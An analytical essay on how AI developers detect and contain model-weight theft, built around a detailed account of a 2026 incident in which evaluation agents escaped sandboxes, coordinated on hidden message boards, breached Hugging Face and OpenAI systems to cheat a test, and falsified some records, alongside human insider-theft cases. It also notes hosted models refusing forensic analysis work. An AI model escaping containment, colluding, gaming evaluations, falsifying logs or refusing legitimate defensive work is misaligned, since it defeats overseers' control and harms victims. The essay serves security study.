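A developer would do better with two kinds of test, because no single test can both search for unknown gaps and produce a large sample. Skilled outsiders would run a long campaign, perhaps once a year, to look for routes the company had overlooked. Between campaigns, a few people outside the security team could copy a dummy checkpoint at unpredictable times, including nights and holidays, and record how long the staff took to stop each copy.

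The short tests would take little enough effort to repeat. If the company ran one a week for a year and stopped every copy in time, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 5.6%. That bound would apply only to copies like the ones tested, so the organisers should vary the account, the speed, the destination and the storage system. They should also include the neocloud in the tests if the company needs its help to cut the connection.

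All of these tests carry risks because they take place on systems the company needs. The European Commission warns of crashes, damage to live systems and the disclosure of data. A developer could lose a training run, or a thief could later find a path to the real weights that was opened for the testers. The EU rules address part of this by requiring testers to remove their backdoors, shut down their remote control of the bank's systems and delete stolen passwords. A dummy checkpoint also helps, because testers can prove they could have taken the real weights by taking the dummy instead.

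Red-team test reports are dangerous because they describe the attack routes that worked. The Dutch central bank's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report format* (DNB, 2026) restricts even the summary to the tested institution's own stakeholders and the authorities involved. Developers could keep such details private and still publish the number of tests, the share they stopped in time and who checked the results.

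## The July 2026 intrusion at OpenAI and Hugging Face

Nobody planned the July 2026 intrusion at OpenAI and Hugging Face, but it was close to an unannounced live test of their incident response. It is better evidence of how the two companies respond than any exercise either has described, even though the attackers were AI agents and were not trying to obtain model weights.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, with some of the models' usual safeguards turned off. Agents that should have stayed in isolated test environments got onto the internet, broke into Hugging Face's production systems and later took over parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. They were apparently trying to cheat on the evaluation.

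Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI's own technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides a partial check. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research and analysed about 1,300 records of what agents did and how they reasoned. They took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. They did not assess OpenAI's investigation or planned fixes, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The evidence for the response times is therefore OpenAI's own account and whatever CrowdStrike checked.

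### OpenAI's missed chances

According to OpenAI, agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face production server at 04:38 on July 11 (all times are UTC). OpenAI's staff had already received three signals by then. The package server in the table ran Artifactory, which let OpenAI give agents the software they needed without giving them internet access.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did | Timing relative to the Hugging Face breach | Stage that failed |
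|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no shutdown | 45 days before | Escalation |
| June 27 | Agents were using the package server to communicate and to move through the network | Let the evaluation run continue | 2 weeks before | Escalation and containment |
| July 5 | Agents had administrator-level control of the package server | Rebuilt the server; resumed cyber evaluations on July 7 | 5 days before | Investigation |
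| July 8–10 | Nothing, though agents were back on the internet | Nothing | Up to 3 days before | Detection |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced an attack by AI agents | Asked whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | 6 days after | Investigation |
| July 19 | Agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure | Began stopping the runs after 5 hours 34 minutes | 8 days after | Containment |

A team noticed the problem in May, but OpenAI says that around July 5, some 40 days later, neither the message board nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. OpenAI does not say whom the team told.

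The response on June 27 began well. The alert came within about 28 hours of agents gaining administrator control of the package server at 20:15 on June 26. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop. They were probably influenced by the type of evaluation, because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software and suspicious traffic can look like the test working properly. They also seem to have missed the administrator access, which OpenAI says it discovered on July 5, almost nine days after agents gained it.

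Even the July 5 discovery involved some luck, since a quieter intruder would not have caused the outage that led to it. The agents had used the package server so heavily that it failed late on July 4, and responders noticed the unusual activity while restoring it. They then acted quickly, opening a security incident at 19:50, taking the server offline, preserving its storage and revoking the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running about five and a half hours later.

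The responders had closed only the routes they knew about, a mistake NIST's guidance warns against. At 00:06 on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet again by another route. Rebuilding the server also couldn't remove what the models had learned. OpenAI had trained the main model involved while agents were using the earlier message board, and its agents soon created a new board.

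Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not notice this activity at the time, as people familiar with the investigation had already told Reuters in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

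Hugging Face's public disclosure on July 16 gave OpenAI another chance to notice that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face wrote that the attacker was an autonomous agent system that appeared to use security research software. OpenAI was running thousands of agents on a hacking evaluation that month, but it contacted Hugging Face only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's report dates this contact to July 17. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a conference talk by OpenAI, dates it to July 16. The connection is easy to see in hindsight, but a developer running such evaluations could routinely search its own logs whenever someone reports an attack by unidentified agents.

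If each of the three signals before the breach had given OpenAI an independent, even chance of stopping the agents, it would have missed all three only one time in eight. A common cause seems more likely than bad luck. Staff apparently treated each signal as a local problem with an evaluation or a server, and nobody with enough authority put them together. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI conceding that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

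The detection delay depends heavily on which event the assessor counts from. Agents first used the package server to reach the internet at 18:24 on May 26, almost 54 days before the alert on July 19. The delay is eleven and a half days if counted from their return to the internet on July 8, and nearly zero if counted from the July 19 attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, because the alert is the first event OpenAI lists for that day. A company could truthfully report any of these figures, so an assessor should ask for the date of the earliest related act as well as the delay.

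### Stopping the agents

The July 19 alert came at 12:03, or 5:03 on Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They took control of an underlying server at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

OpenAI doesn't say when a person first looked at the alert, so the delay of 5 hours 34 minutes could have come from slow escalation, slow investigation or both. OpenAI needs better paging if escalation was slow, and better tools or a rule that lets staff stop a run before they understand the alert if investigation was slow. June 27 was a Saturday and July 5 was a Sunday, which may be a coincidence, but a company whose agents run all weekend needs responders who can make decisions on weekends.

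Part of the July 19 attack relied on key material that agents had left behind after a compromise of the package server on July 13. A different internal model, in a separate evaluation run, found this material and used it to regain administrator access. Because OpenAI had missed the July 13 compromise, nobody had replaced the key.

On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running at all, initially denied outbound network access to all workloads in the affected research environment, and later removed the package server from it. Responders deleted the administrator account created on July 19 at 00:55, about eight hours after the agents had made it. They also ended six programs that agents had started on the cluster and disabled 311 repositories used for messages. These steps probably removed most of the agents' ability to do harm outside OpenAI, so a reasonable estimate is that practical containment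 took about a day from the alert.

On the same day, OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Its investigators had found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own incident response. Its investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's package server and the outside account that held the files. Each company had part of the evidence, and they connected it only because OpenAI contacted Hugging Face. A developer investigating stolen weights may similarly need logs from a neocloud, a software supplier or another victim, and it will get them faster if it already knows whom to contact.

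Finding every copy of the models took longer. OpenAI says that by July 23 staff had reported shutting down all workloads that used the family of internal research models, and had locked down the model weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and inference (running a trained model) related to the main model and models derived from it. It then found another checkpoint from the same family, which was receiving little traffic, and shut it down on July 29, ten days after the alert and six days after the family had been reported shut down.

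The forgotten checkpoint is one of the most relevant details for weight theft. There's no indication that it did any damage, but if a developer doesn't know where a copy of a model is stored, it can't guard that copy well or check whether a thief copied it. OpenAI later moved the affected checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original research locations. An assessor could test for this problem without any attack by choosing a model and asking the company to list every copy within an hour.

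OpenAI's shutdown decision was also relatively easy, because it was stopping an evaluation and a research model it had never intended to release. Responding to a theft from the servers that run ChatGPT could require cutting off paying customers, so a fast shutdown in July wouldn't have shown that OpenAI would act as quickly in that case.

### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face itself detected the attack on its systems, days before either company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. It used AI models to sort security data and correlate signals that might have looked harmless separately. Vectra AI, which sells detection products, argues that Hugging Face caught the intruder by correlating anomalies that were individually just noise.

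But the detection system assigned the wrong severity to the signals and did not page the on-call staff, which delayed the response, according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's technical timeline. Hugging Face's initial disclosure is consistent with this. It says that the intruder moved through internal systems "over a weekend" and that the company had since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

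Both companies therefore had a problem with escalation. OpenAI's staff knew about suspicious activity but did not treat it as urgent, while at Hugging Face software rated it too low. An automated triage system can repeat this error every time a certain pattern appears. Companies that use one should test its severity ratings as well as its detections, for example by checking which of last month's confirmed incidents would have been rated urgent enough to wake someone.

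The last action that Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 on Monday, July 13, about 57 and a half hours after data was first extracted from its production systems. It is unclear how much of that time was due to the missed page, because the public accounts do not give the exact time of the first strong signal. Agents downloaded Hugging Face's private source code at 00:50 on Monday, a little over 44 hours after the first extraction. If the system had identified the attack on Saturday and paged someone, responders would have had a good chance of preventing the download.

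The 57 and a half hours are also an imperfect measure of containment. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 attacker actions on Saturday, 3,892 on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs ended early on Sunday for reasons they could not determine. Some of the decline may therefore have had nothing to do with Hugging Face, and a human thief would not have been cut off in this way.

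ZenML reports that once Hugging Face's security team became involved, the team identified the vulnerable part of the system, shut it down and cut off internal network access. The company rebuilt the compromised clusters and replaced credentials, even for some systems the agents had not accessed. It publicly disclosed the intrusion within three days of the last recorded action, before it knew who was responsible.

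### Investigating with AI

During Hugging Face's forensic work, hosted models refused to analyse the attack, which shows that a tool can fail when a company needs it. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to ZenML.

After switching to GLM-5.2 on its own machines, Hugging Face recovered a key that let it read material the agents had disguised. It eventually found roughly four times as many stolen secrets as its first search had. If it had stopped after that first search, the list responders used to decide which secrets to replace would have omitted about three-quarters of them, and the intrusion would have been poorly contained.

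Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly warns companies not to assume that their response tools will work on real attacker material. Both seem right, and a company can easily follow the second by running its tools on files from an old attack.

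The refusals may be less of a problem for frontier developers, which can use their own models without the filters customers face. They are probably more of a problem for neoclouds and smaller companies. But a frontier developer should consider what happens if an incident affects the systems its own models run on. In July, OpenAI had to stop using some of its models because those models had carried out the attack.

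### The logs behind the reconstruction

Hugging Face reconstructed 17,613 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. Few companies have published such a detailed account of an intrusion. Whether a company could reconstruct a theft of model weights in the same detail depends on where the evidence came from.

According to the technical timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents ran the attack from a server they had taken over, which belonged to a user of another company's cloud service. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that server. It used them to work out which commands the agents had run, then matched those commands with records from its own data-processing machines and API.

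The detail in the reconstruction therefore came largely from records the attackers had left on someone else's server. A careful attacker would probably delete such records, keep them out of the victim's reach, or never create them, leaving the victim with only its own logs. Hugging Face's logs were apparently good enough to detect the intrusion, but they probably would not have supported the same reconstruction alone.

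The agents also left evidence in public. In SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a threat intelligence firm describes finding two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents had stored stolen files and tools. The firm listed 544 objects and recovered 510 (94%). Someone who stole a valuable model would have a strong reason to keep it out of public repositories, at least until they wanted to publish or sell it.

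Many of the agents' records included their reasoning in plain language, which gave OpenAI's investigators an even more unusual source of evidence. Agents wrote down that they had found other agents, what they planned to do and sometimes that the plan was outside their task. Human thieves rarely explain themselves in the victim's logs, so investigators usually have to infer their intentions from their actions. An engineer who opened a checkpoint at night, for example, may have been stealing it or fixing a failed job.

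Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records the team evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs used by its graders or monitors. Both can be true if OpenAI kept another copy that the agents couldn't reach. These findings support RAND's recommendation to send logs to a separate network, especially since the agents had read credentials for OpenAI's monitoring sensors. OpenAI does not report that the agents used those credentials to interfere with the monitoring.

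Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction in the logs a company reviewed does not prove that nothing was taken. After a suspected weight theft, investigators should state which routes they had logs for, over what period, and how small a transfer those logs would have revealed. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether "we found no evidence that the weights left" reflects a thorough check or very limited logs.

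### OpenAI's new response targets

OpenAI has since linked its monitoring software for models' reasoning and actions with a system that alerts security and research staff. It aims to notify them within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

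Together these targets allow about an hour between an alert and a pause. On July 19, meeting them would have meant a pause by 13:03, one hour and forty minutes before agents read the 956 secrets. If staff meet them, the targets are a considerable improvement on the actual time of 5 hours 34 minutes. Unlike most company statements about security, they are also specific enough to check after a later incident.

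The second target would also have changed the decision on June 27. The alert that day was not a false positive, because agents were using the package server in ways OpenAI had not intended. Under the new rule, staff should have paused the run while they investigated. Pausing is now the default, which it seems not to have been before. But staff could still make the same misjudgement if they are allowed to label activity a false positive because they know which evaluation caused it. OpenAI could prevent that by defining a false positive as an alert about something that did not happen.

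The targets do not cover the time it takes to detect an intrusion. The 30 minutes start when the monitor surfaces the activity, so OpenAI could meet the targets every time even if the monitor took a week to notice an intrusion. The targets also apply to the monitoring of AI models, and a human thief does not produce machine-readable reasoning to monitor. For network intrusions, OpenAI lists other improvements, including new sensors, decoys that trigger an alert when touched, and detection of unusually large transfers, but gives no response times for these.

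Even if OpenAI applied the same one-hour response time to weight theft, it would sometimes be too slow. At 100 megabytes a second, an intruder could send out a one-terabyte checkpoint, compressed to 250 gigabytes, in about 42 minutes. OpenAI would need a faster response for the systems that store weights, or a limit on how quickly data can leave them.

Many of the other changes were still unfinished when OpenAI published its report in August. Under headings that read "Changes made", OpenAI wrote that it was developing a tool to stop evaluations across the company and working on a way to end them automatically if nobody answers a page. It was also still writing rules on which signals require escalation and who may pause activity or isolate systems. These are the right problems to work on, since uncertainty about them helps explain what happened in May and June. An assessor should ask to see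 the finished versions and a test of each.

### The claim of a day's warning

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring system would have detected the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The timeline makes this plausible. Agents reached the internet at 00:06 on July 8, so the monitor would have had more than 52 hours to raise an alert by 04:38 on July 10, a day before the breach.

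It would also have had many chances. More than 50 agents found the message board within a few hours of its first message on July 8, according to Wijk and colleagues, and often expressed excitement about it in their reasoning. If a monitor had only a 5% chance of flagging each of 50 agents, and those chances were independent, it would have flagged at least one with probability

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92.

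With a 1% chance for each agent, this falls to about 39%. The chances would not really be independent, because a monitor that misclassifies one agent's behavior will probably misclassify the same behavior in others. Still, so many agents stated their plans so openly that a monitor designed to look for this behavior should have found some of them.

It is harder to find them without raising too many false alarms. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on an evaluation that asked them to attack software. If the monitor wrongly flagged one in 200 of 20,000 agents, it would raise 100 false alarms. Staff would need 50 hours to review them at half an hour each, and might start to dismiss real alerts. OpenAI's report gives no false-alarm rate alongside the claim.

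Hindsight is another problem. OpenAI says that knowing about the incident helped it improve how well its later reviews find this sort of behaviour. If the current monitor benefited in the same way, a rerun on July's records could overstate how well it would detect a new incident. OpenAI's finding that another safeguard, in preliminary experiments, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tested has the same weakness. METR and Redwood did not verify either claim, because OpenAI's remediation was outside the scope of their investigation.

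More importantly, paging the security team does not guarantee a pause. OpenAI's responders had received an alert two weeks before the breach and found a serious compromise five days before it, so another alert a day or two before the breach would have helped only if they had acted on it differently. The new rule on pausing is therefore at least as important as the monitor.

OpenAI's response to new incidents is a better test of these changes than a rerun of the July incident, because OpenAI can tune its monitors to catch an incident it already knows about. For each new incident, OpenAI could publish the times of the first unauthorised act, the alert, the page to staff and the pause. Those times would show whether staff met the targets and how much of the delay the targets don't cover.

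### Noisy agents and quiet thieves

A company that missed these agents would arguably miss a human thief too. The agents sent tens of thousands of messages, overloaded a server until it failed and tried thousands of routes that didn't work. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, most of the 17,600 recorded actions failed. A skilled thief would try to avoid all of this, and might log in with one stolen password, act like an ordinary engineer and copy a single set of files over several days.

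A simple calculation illustrates how much difference this could make. Suppose each unauthorised action has a one in a thousand chance of causing an alert that someone recognises. An attacker who takes 17,600 actions would cause about 18 such alerts on average and would almost certainly cause at least one. A thief who takes 50 actions would cause at least one with probability

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 0.05.

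The same defences could therefore catch nearly every swarm of agents but miss 95% of careful thieves. So Hugging Face's success in detecting the agents is weak evidence that it would detect a quiet intruder, particularly because its system correlated many signals and a quiet intruder leaves fewer of them.

The opposite argument is that the causes of OpenAI's failure would not apply to a theft. The agents were in a test that asked them to hack things, so staff had an innocent explanation for each alarm. The same on-call staff would have no such explanation for an unknown person reading the storage system that holds OpenAI's best model, and they might well act immediately. OpenAI had also weakened the models' safeguards for the test, and its monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on employees' use of coding agents rather than research workloads. Its storage for valuable weights may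 have much better protection.

The agents also started inside OpenAI's network. An outside thief has to break in first, which gives the company more chances to notice. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running their first command on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Human intruders may need days or weeks to do the same, which would leave more time to catch them.

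Noise can also hinder defenders. In its technical timeline, Hugging Face lists the amount of evidence defenders have to interpret as one difficulty of attacks by AI agents. Thousands of failed attempts can hide the one that works. A human thief's few unusual actions might stand out more on a system with little other activity, such as a well-isolated weight server, but probably not on a busy research cluster.

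These arguments affect the stages of incident response differently. For detection, the July intrusion is fairly weak evidence about whether a company would notice a quiet thief, and it didn't test the large-transfer alarm, which is the one most specific to weight theft. The largest private file that OpenAI mentions the agents downloading was 731 megabytes. A one-terabyte checkpoint is almost 1,400 times larger. At 100 megabits per second, the file would take about a minute to download and the checkpoint would take 22 hours, so a company that missed the smaller download might still catch the larger one.

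The evidence is much more relevant to what happens after detection. Whether an alert concerns an AI agent or a spy, someone has to tell the people in charge, decide whether to stop valuable work, and check for other ways in. OpenAI's staff had trouble with all three over eight weeks. The innocent explanation excuses some of that trouble on June 27, but it doesn't explain why the evaluations resumed two days after responders found an administrator-level compromise, or why a checkpoint was still running six days after staff reported the shutdown.

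Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, treats the whole event as an ordinary failure of security operations. He argues that OpenAI connected supposedly isolated agents to a shared service without planning for an escape. This understates what was new, since human intruders rarely coordinate in groups of 700. But he is right that most of the mistakes in the response are familiar from other breaches, which makes them more likely to recur in a theft.

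A weight thief could also use AI agents and instruct them to work slowly, avoid failed attempts and clean up afterwards. OpenAI expects attackers to use groups of agents that are more sophisticated than the ones in July. A company would then face the speed of the July agents without the noise that eventually gave them away, and an hour between the alert and the pause might be the most time it has for any step of its response.

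## How long other thefts and intrusions went unnoticed

The July 2026 intrusion did not test whether a company would detect a quiet thief. An employee who copies files they already have permission to read is close to that case. Court documents describe two such cases at AI companies, one at Google and one that xAI alleges, in enough detail to measure how long the copying went unnoticed. Neither is known to have involved model weights, so they are better evidence of how companies notice and investigate theft by employees than of how they would detect a very large file leaving the network.

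### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 as a software engineer for its AI data centers, a job that gave him access to confidential information about the chips and software they use. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account between May 21, 2022 and May 2, 2023. The files described the design of Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer.

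Ding copied text from the original files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. The U.S. Department of Justice says this helped him evade immediate detection but does not explain how. A plausible reason is that each PDF was a new file without the original's name or labels, so software that looked for known confidential documents may not have recognised it.

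Google required two-factor authentication and checked the identity of every device, but Ding was using his own account on his own laptop, so he would have passed both checks. Google also ran a data loss prevention system, which monitors and logs certain transfers, and it logged uploads to services such as Google Drive. Automated tools and human analysts regularly reviewed data on logins and badge scans. Still, nobody appears to have acted on the 2022 and 2023 uploads until the end of 2023.

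Prosecutors and Ding's lawyers disagreed about how tightly Google restricted the files. Prosecutors said that only employees whose work related to the subject could open the most sensitive information. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The jury convicted him, so it must have found that Google took reasonable measures to keep the trade secrets secret. That standard is much lower than RAND's limit of 20 people who may copy a model's weights. If the lawyers' figure is right, a list of everyone with access would barely have helped investigators narrow down the suspects.

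Ding spent almost five months of the upload period in China, from October 29, 2022 to March 25, 2023. Google told employees to report remote work abroad and automatically limited network access for those travelling to China. The indictment does not mention whether Google knew about the trip or limited his access.

### The first alarm about Ding

On December 2, 2023, while in China again, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. Google noticed within six days. On December 8, he told a Google investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving. He signed a statement saying he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted any non-public information from his job. The same day, another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the US to make it look as though he was at work.

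Google did not suspend the engineer's network access for another three weeks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* summarises trial evidence that he downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26. He could therefore still make another copy after Google had found the theft and spoken to him, and after he had signed the statement.

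His appearance at an investor conference in Beijing on November 24, where he presented himself as the chief executive of a Chinese AI startup, finally exposed him. On December 29, Google's security officials received a tip about his activities there, according to The Wire China. Google then suspended his access, remotely locked his laptop and searched his network history, which revealed the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Investigators also watched video of the building's entrance and saw the other employee scanning his badge.

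The first upload had taken place 587 days earlier, and the last of the main series 241 days earlier. An assessor who heard only about the December 2 upload would conclude that Google's detection delay was six days at most, which is accurate for that upload but very misleading about the theft as a whole.

When someone searched Google's logs, they still held a record of uploads from more than nineteen months earlier. Google could presumably have run the same search on December 8, and not doing so was the mistake about scope that NIST warns of. With a rule that any confirmed upload to a personal account triggers a search of that employee's whole history, Google would probably have found the theft three weeks sooner, before the download to his computer.

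Investigators took longer to work out how much he had copied. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) put the number at more than 500 files, and the superseding indictment eleven months later put it at more than 1,000. "More than 500" was still correct, and prosecutors had added new categories of trade secrets in the meantime. But the FBI had searched the personal account in January 2024, so investigators already had the stolen files when they gave the lower figure. A company that has only its own logs should be at least as careful when it first estimates how much was taken.

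In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, and on September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than twelve months in prison (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

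None of this changes the delays much. According to Bloomberg Government, the defence mostly argued at trial that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell them. The defence had good reason to challenge the dates, so the dates are better supported than most company accounts of a breach.

### From documents to weights

Ding's method would not work for model weights, because a terabyte of numbers is too much to paste into a notes app. His PDFs were probably far too small to set off an alarm for large transfers. A thousand PDFs averaging one megabyte each would total one gigabyte, a thousandth of a one-terabyte checkpoint.

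That seems reassuring for weight security until one considers how much time he had. Spread over 587 days, a one-terabyte checkpoint comes to

1,000 GB ÷ 587 days ≈ 1.7 GB per day,

roughly what a couple of hours of video calls use. If the thief first compressed the file to 250 gigabytes, it would be about 0.4 gigabytes a day. An employee would need continuing access to the file and somewhere to put the pieces, and a well-isolated weight server should prevent both. But an alarm for sudden large transfers would probably miss someone this patient, though the running totals that RAND recommends at SL3 might not.

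The mistakes in December apply more directly. An investigator who finds that an engineer has moved part of a checkpoint to a personal account will also hear an explanation, perhaps that the engineer wanted to test something at home. Believing it without checking the logs would be just as serious a mistake, and a signed promise to delete the weights would not prove that no copy remained.

### xAI's allegations against Xuechen Li

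In xAI's account, the theft was noticed much sooner. Its *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Xuechen Li, a former engineer, copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on July 25, 2025. Li was one of the company's first engineers, helped train its Grok models and had access to components across all of its technology. The complaint gives only xAI's side, and no court had tested its claims when xAI filed it on August 28.

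According to xAI, Li copied the files on the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI, and left on August 1. xAI says it discovered the copying on August 11 during a routine review of logs from its security software. That was 17 days after the alleged copying, ten days after Li left, and eight days before he was due to start at OpenAI.

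xAI says that Li renamed and compressed the files and deleted his browser history and system logs. The review succeeded anyway, presumably because the security software kept its records somewhere he could not delete them. But xAI describes the software as designed to detect and prevent exfiltration, and on xAI's own account it prevented nothing here. The complaint mentions no alert on July 25 either. If the software did raise one, it took 17 days for someone to act on it, and if it did not, the company depended on the schedule of its log reviews.

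xAI also says that it used NIST SP 800-171, the standard RAND includes in SL3, as the baseline for its internal security. The company was writing to persuade a court that it protected its secrets, so it had a reason to describe its security favourably. Even taken at face value, following the standard did not make detection fast enough to matter. A one-terabyte file sent at one megabyte a second would have finished copying more than five days before the review.

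xAI responded the same day, August 11, by emailing Li a demand for the data. It met him and his lawyer on August 14 and 15. It alleges that he admitted, in person and in a handwritten statement, that he had taken the files and covered his tracks. On August 18 he agreed to let forensic experts examine his devices and accounts.

xAI then found that it did not have the password for the account that mattered most. Li had allegedly changed it on August 11, after receiving the demand letter, and his lawyer said he did not remember the new one. Investigators also found accounts that he had not disclosed. At the time of the complaint, xAI still could not say exactly how much he had taken.

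The letter therefore seems to have warned Li before xAI had secured the evidence. Going to court first might have avoided this, but it would have taken time, which Li could have used to pass on the files. xAI had no good option by then, because the copy was in an account it did not control. A company that detects a transfer in progress can cut the connection.

The complaint lists model weights among xAI's trade secrets, but it describes what Li took more vaguely, as "cutting-edge AI technologies with features superior to those offered by ChatGPT". That could cover anything from source code to a document about future products, so the description is not enough to count this as an alleged weight theft.

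xAI also sued OpenAI. A judge dismissed that suit for a second time in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, and described the hiring practices that xAI complained about as routine. The dismissal concerns OpenAI's conduct and does not settle whether Li copied the files.

### Signed promises from departing staff

Like Ding, Li signed a statement about his employer's information. On his last day, he certified that he had returned all of xAI's documents and had searched diligently for any others. xAI says that because of this certification, it let him leave "without any further investigation into his conduct".

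A false statement of this kind makes a lawsuit easier to win, but such statements are poor evidence that nothing is missing, because a thief will sign one too. A log search can distinguish a thief from an honest employee, at least if the logs cover the route the thief used. At xAI, the records that exposed the copying came from a week before Li's last day. Searching them when he resigned might have cut the delay in detection from 17 days to three.

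An assessor could ask for a list of the last ten people to leave who had access to sensitive systems, and for evidence that someone searched each person's transfers before their account closed. The search should go back at least a year, because Ding made the last upload in his main series almost eight months before he resigned. This check would still miss people who steal but don't leave the company.

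### The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal forum

An outsider broke into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The New York Times first reported the break-in in July 2024, and wrote that the hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models.

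OpenAI's executives told employees about the hack at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board, but they did not tell the public or the FBI. According to the newspaper, they reasoned that the hacker had not stolen information about customers or partners, and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

This account gives neither the date of the break-in nor the date OpenAI noticed it, so the detection delay cannot be calculated. The clearest figure is the gap of about fifteen months between the staff meeting and the news report. During that time, anyone judging OpenAI by its public record would have missed the case.

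The executives may have been right about the hacker, but responders often struggle to identify an intruder, and law enforcement may have information about similar attacks that a company lacks. If the company doesn't report the intrusion, nobody outside checks its conclusion. The case is modest evidence that OpenAI kept its model weights separate from its office systems in 2023. Because the hacker never reached the model systems, it is weak evidence about how fast the company would have noticed an intruder there.

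### AI agents in other organisations' systems

Three further incidents involving AI agents came to light in 2026. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations, beginning in April. In September, Google confirmed an incident from May. In the third, agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 18. OpenAI knew about it in August, and the Australian government received a report on September 10.

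The first two cases give only an upper limit on how long detection took. Anthropic's disclosure came three to four months after the earliest breach, but the company must have learned of the breach before publishing. The same is true of Google's confirmation. Treating the date of an announcement as the date of detection would make a company that investigates carefully before speaking look slower to notice intrusions than it is.

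The delay in detection and the delay in reporting are easier to separate in the Medicare case. The government received a report 84 days after the access. OpenAI took 44 to 74 of those days to learn of the access, depending on the day in August when it found out, and the government waited the remaining 10 to 40 days. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it learned that its agents were responsible, so it was able to move faster.

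Telling the affected organisation matters because it may be the only one that can fix the vulnerability or replace its passwords. A developer whose weights are stolen could face the same delay if a neocloud or software supplier detects the intrusion first and takes a month to decide what to tell the developer.

Otherwise, these incidents are only indirect evidence about weight theft, because a human thief doesn't leave the kind of records an AI agent does. A long delay is a reason to doubt that a company quickly reviews evidence it already has, but quick detection would be little evidence that it could find an outsider.

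### The delays side by side

Dashes in the table mark details that are missing or unclear.

| Case | First act | Detection | Who noticed | Notice to those affected | What was taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google | May 21, 2022 | December 29, 2023 (a later upload by December 8) | Google, after a tip | Google was the victim | More than 1,000 files on chips and data center software |
| Li at xAI (alleged) | July 25, 2025 | August 11, 2025 | xAI, in a log review | xAI was the victim | Confidential files; amount unknown |
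| OpenAI's forum | Early 2023; exact date unknown | Unknown; by April 2023 | — | Staff told in April 2023; public report in July 2024 | Details of AI designs from staff discussions |
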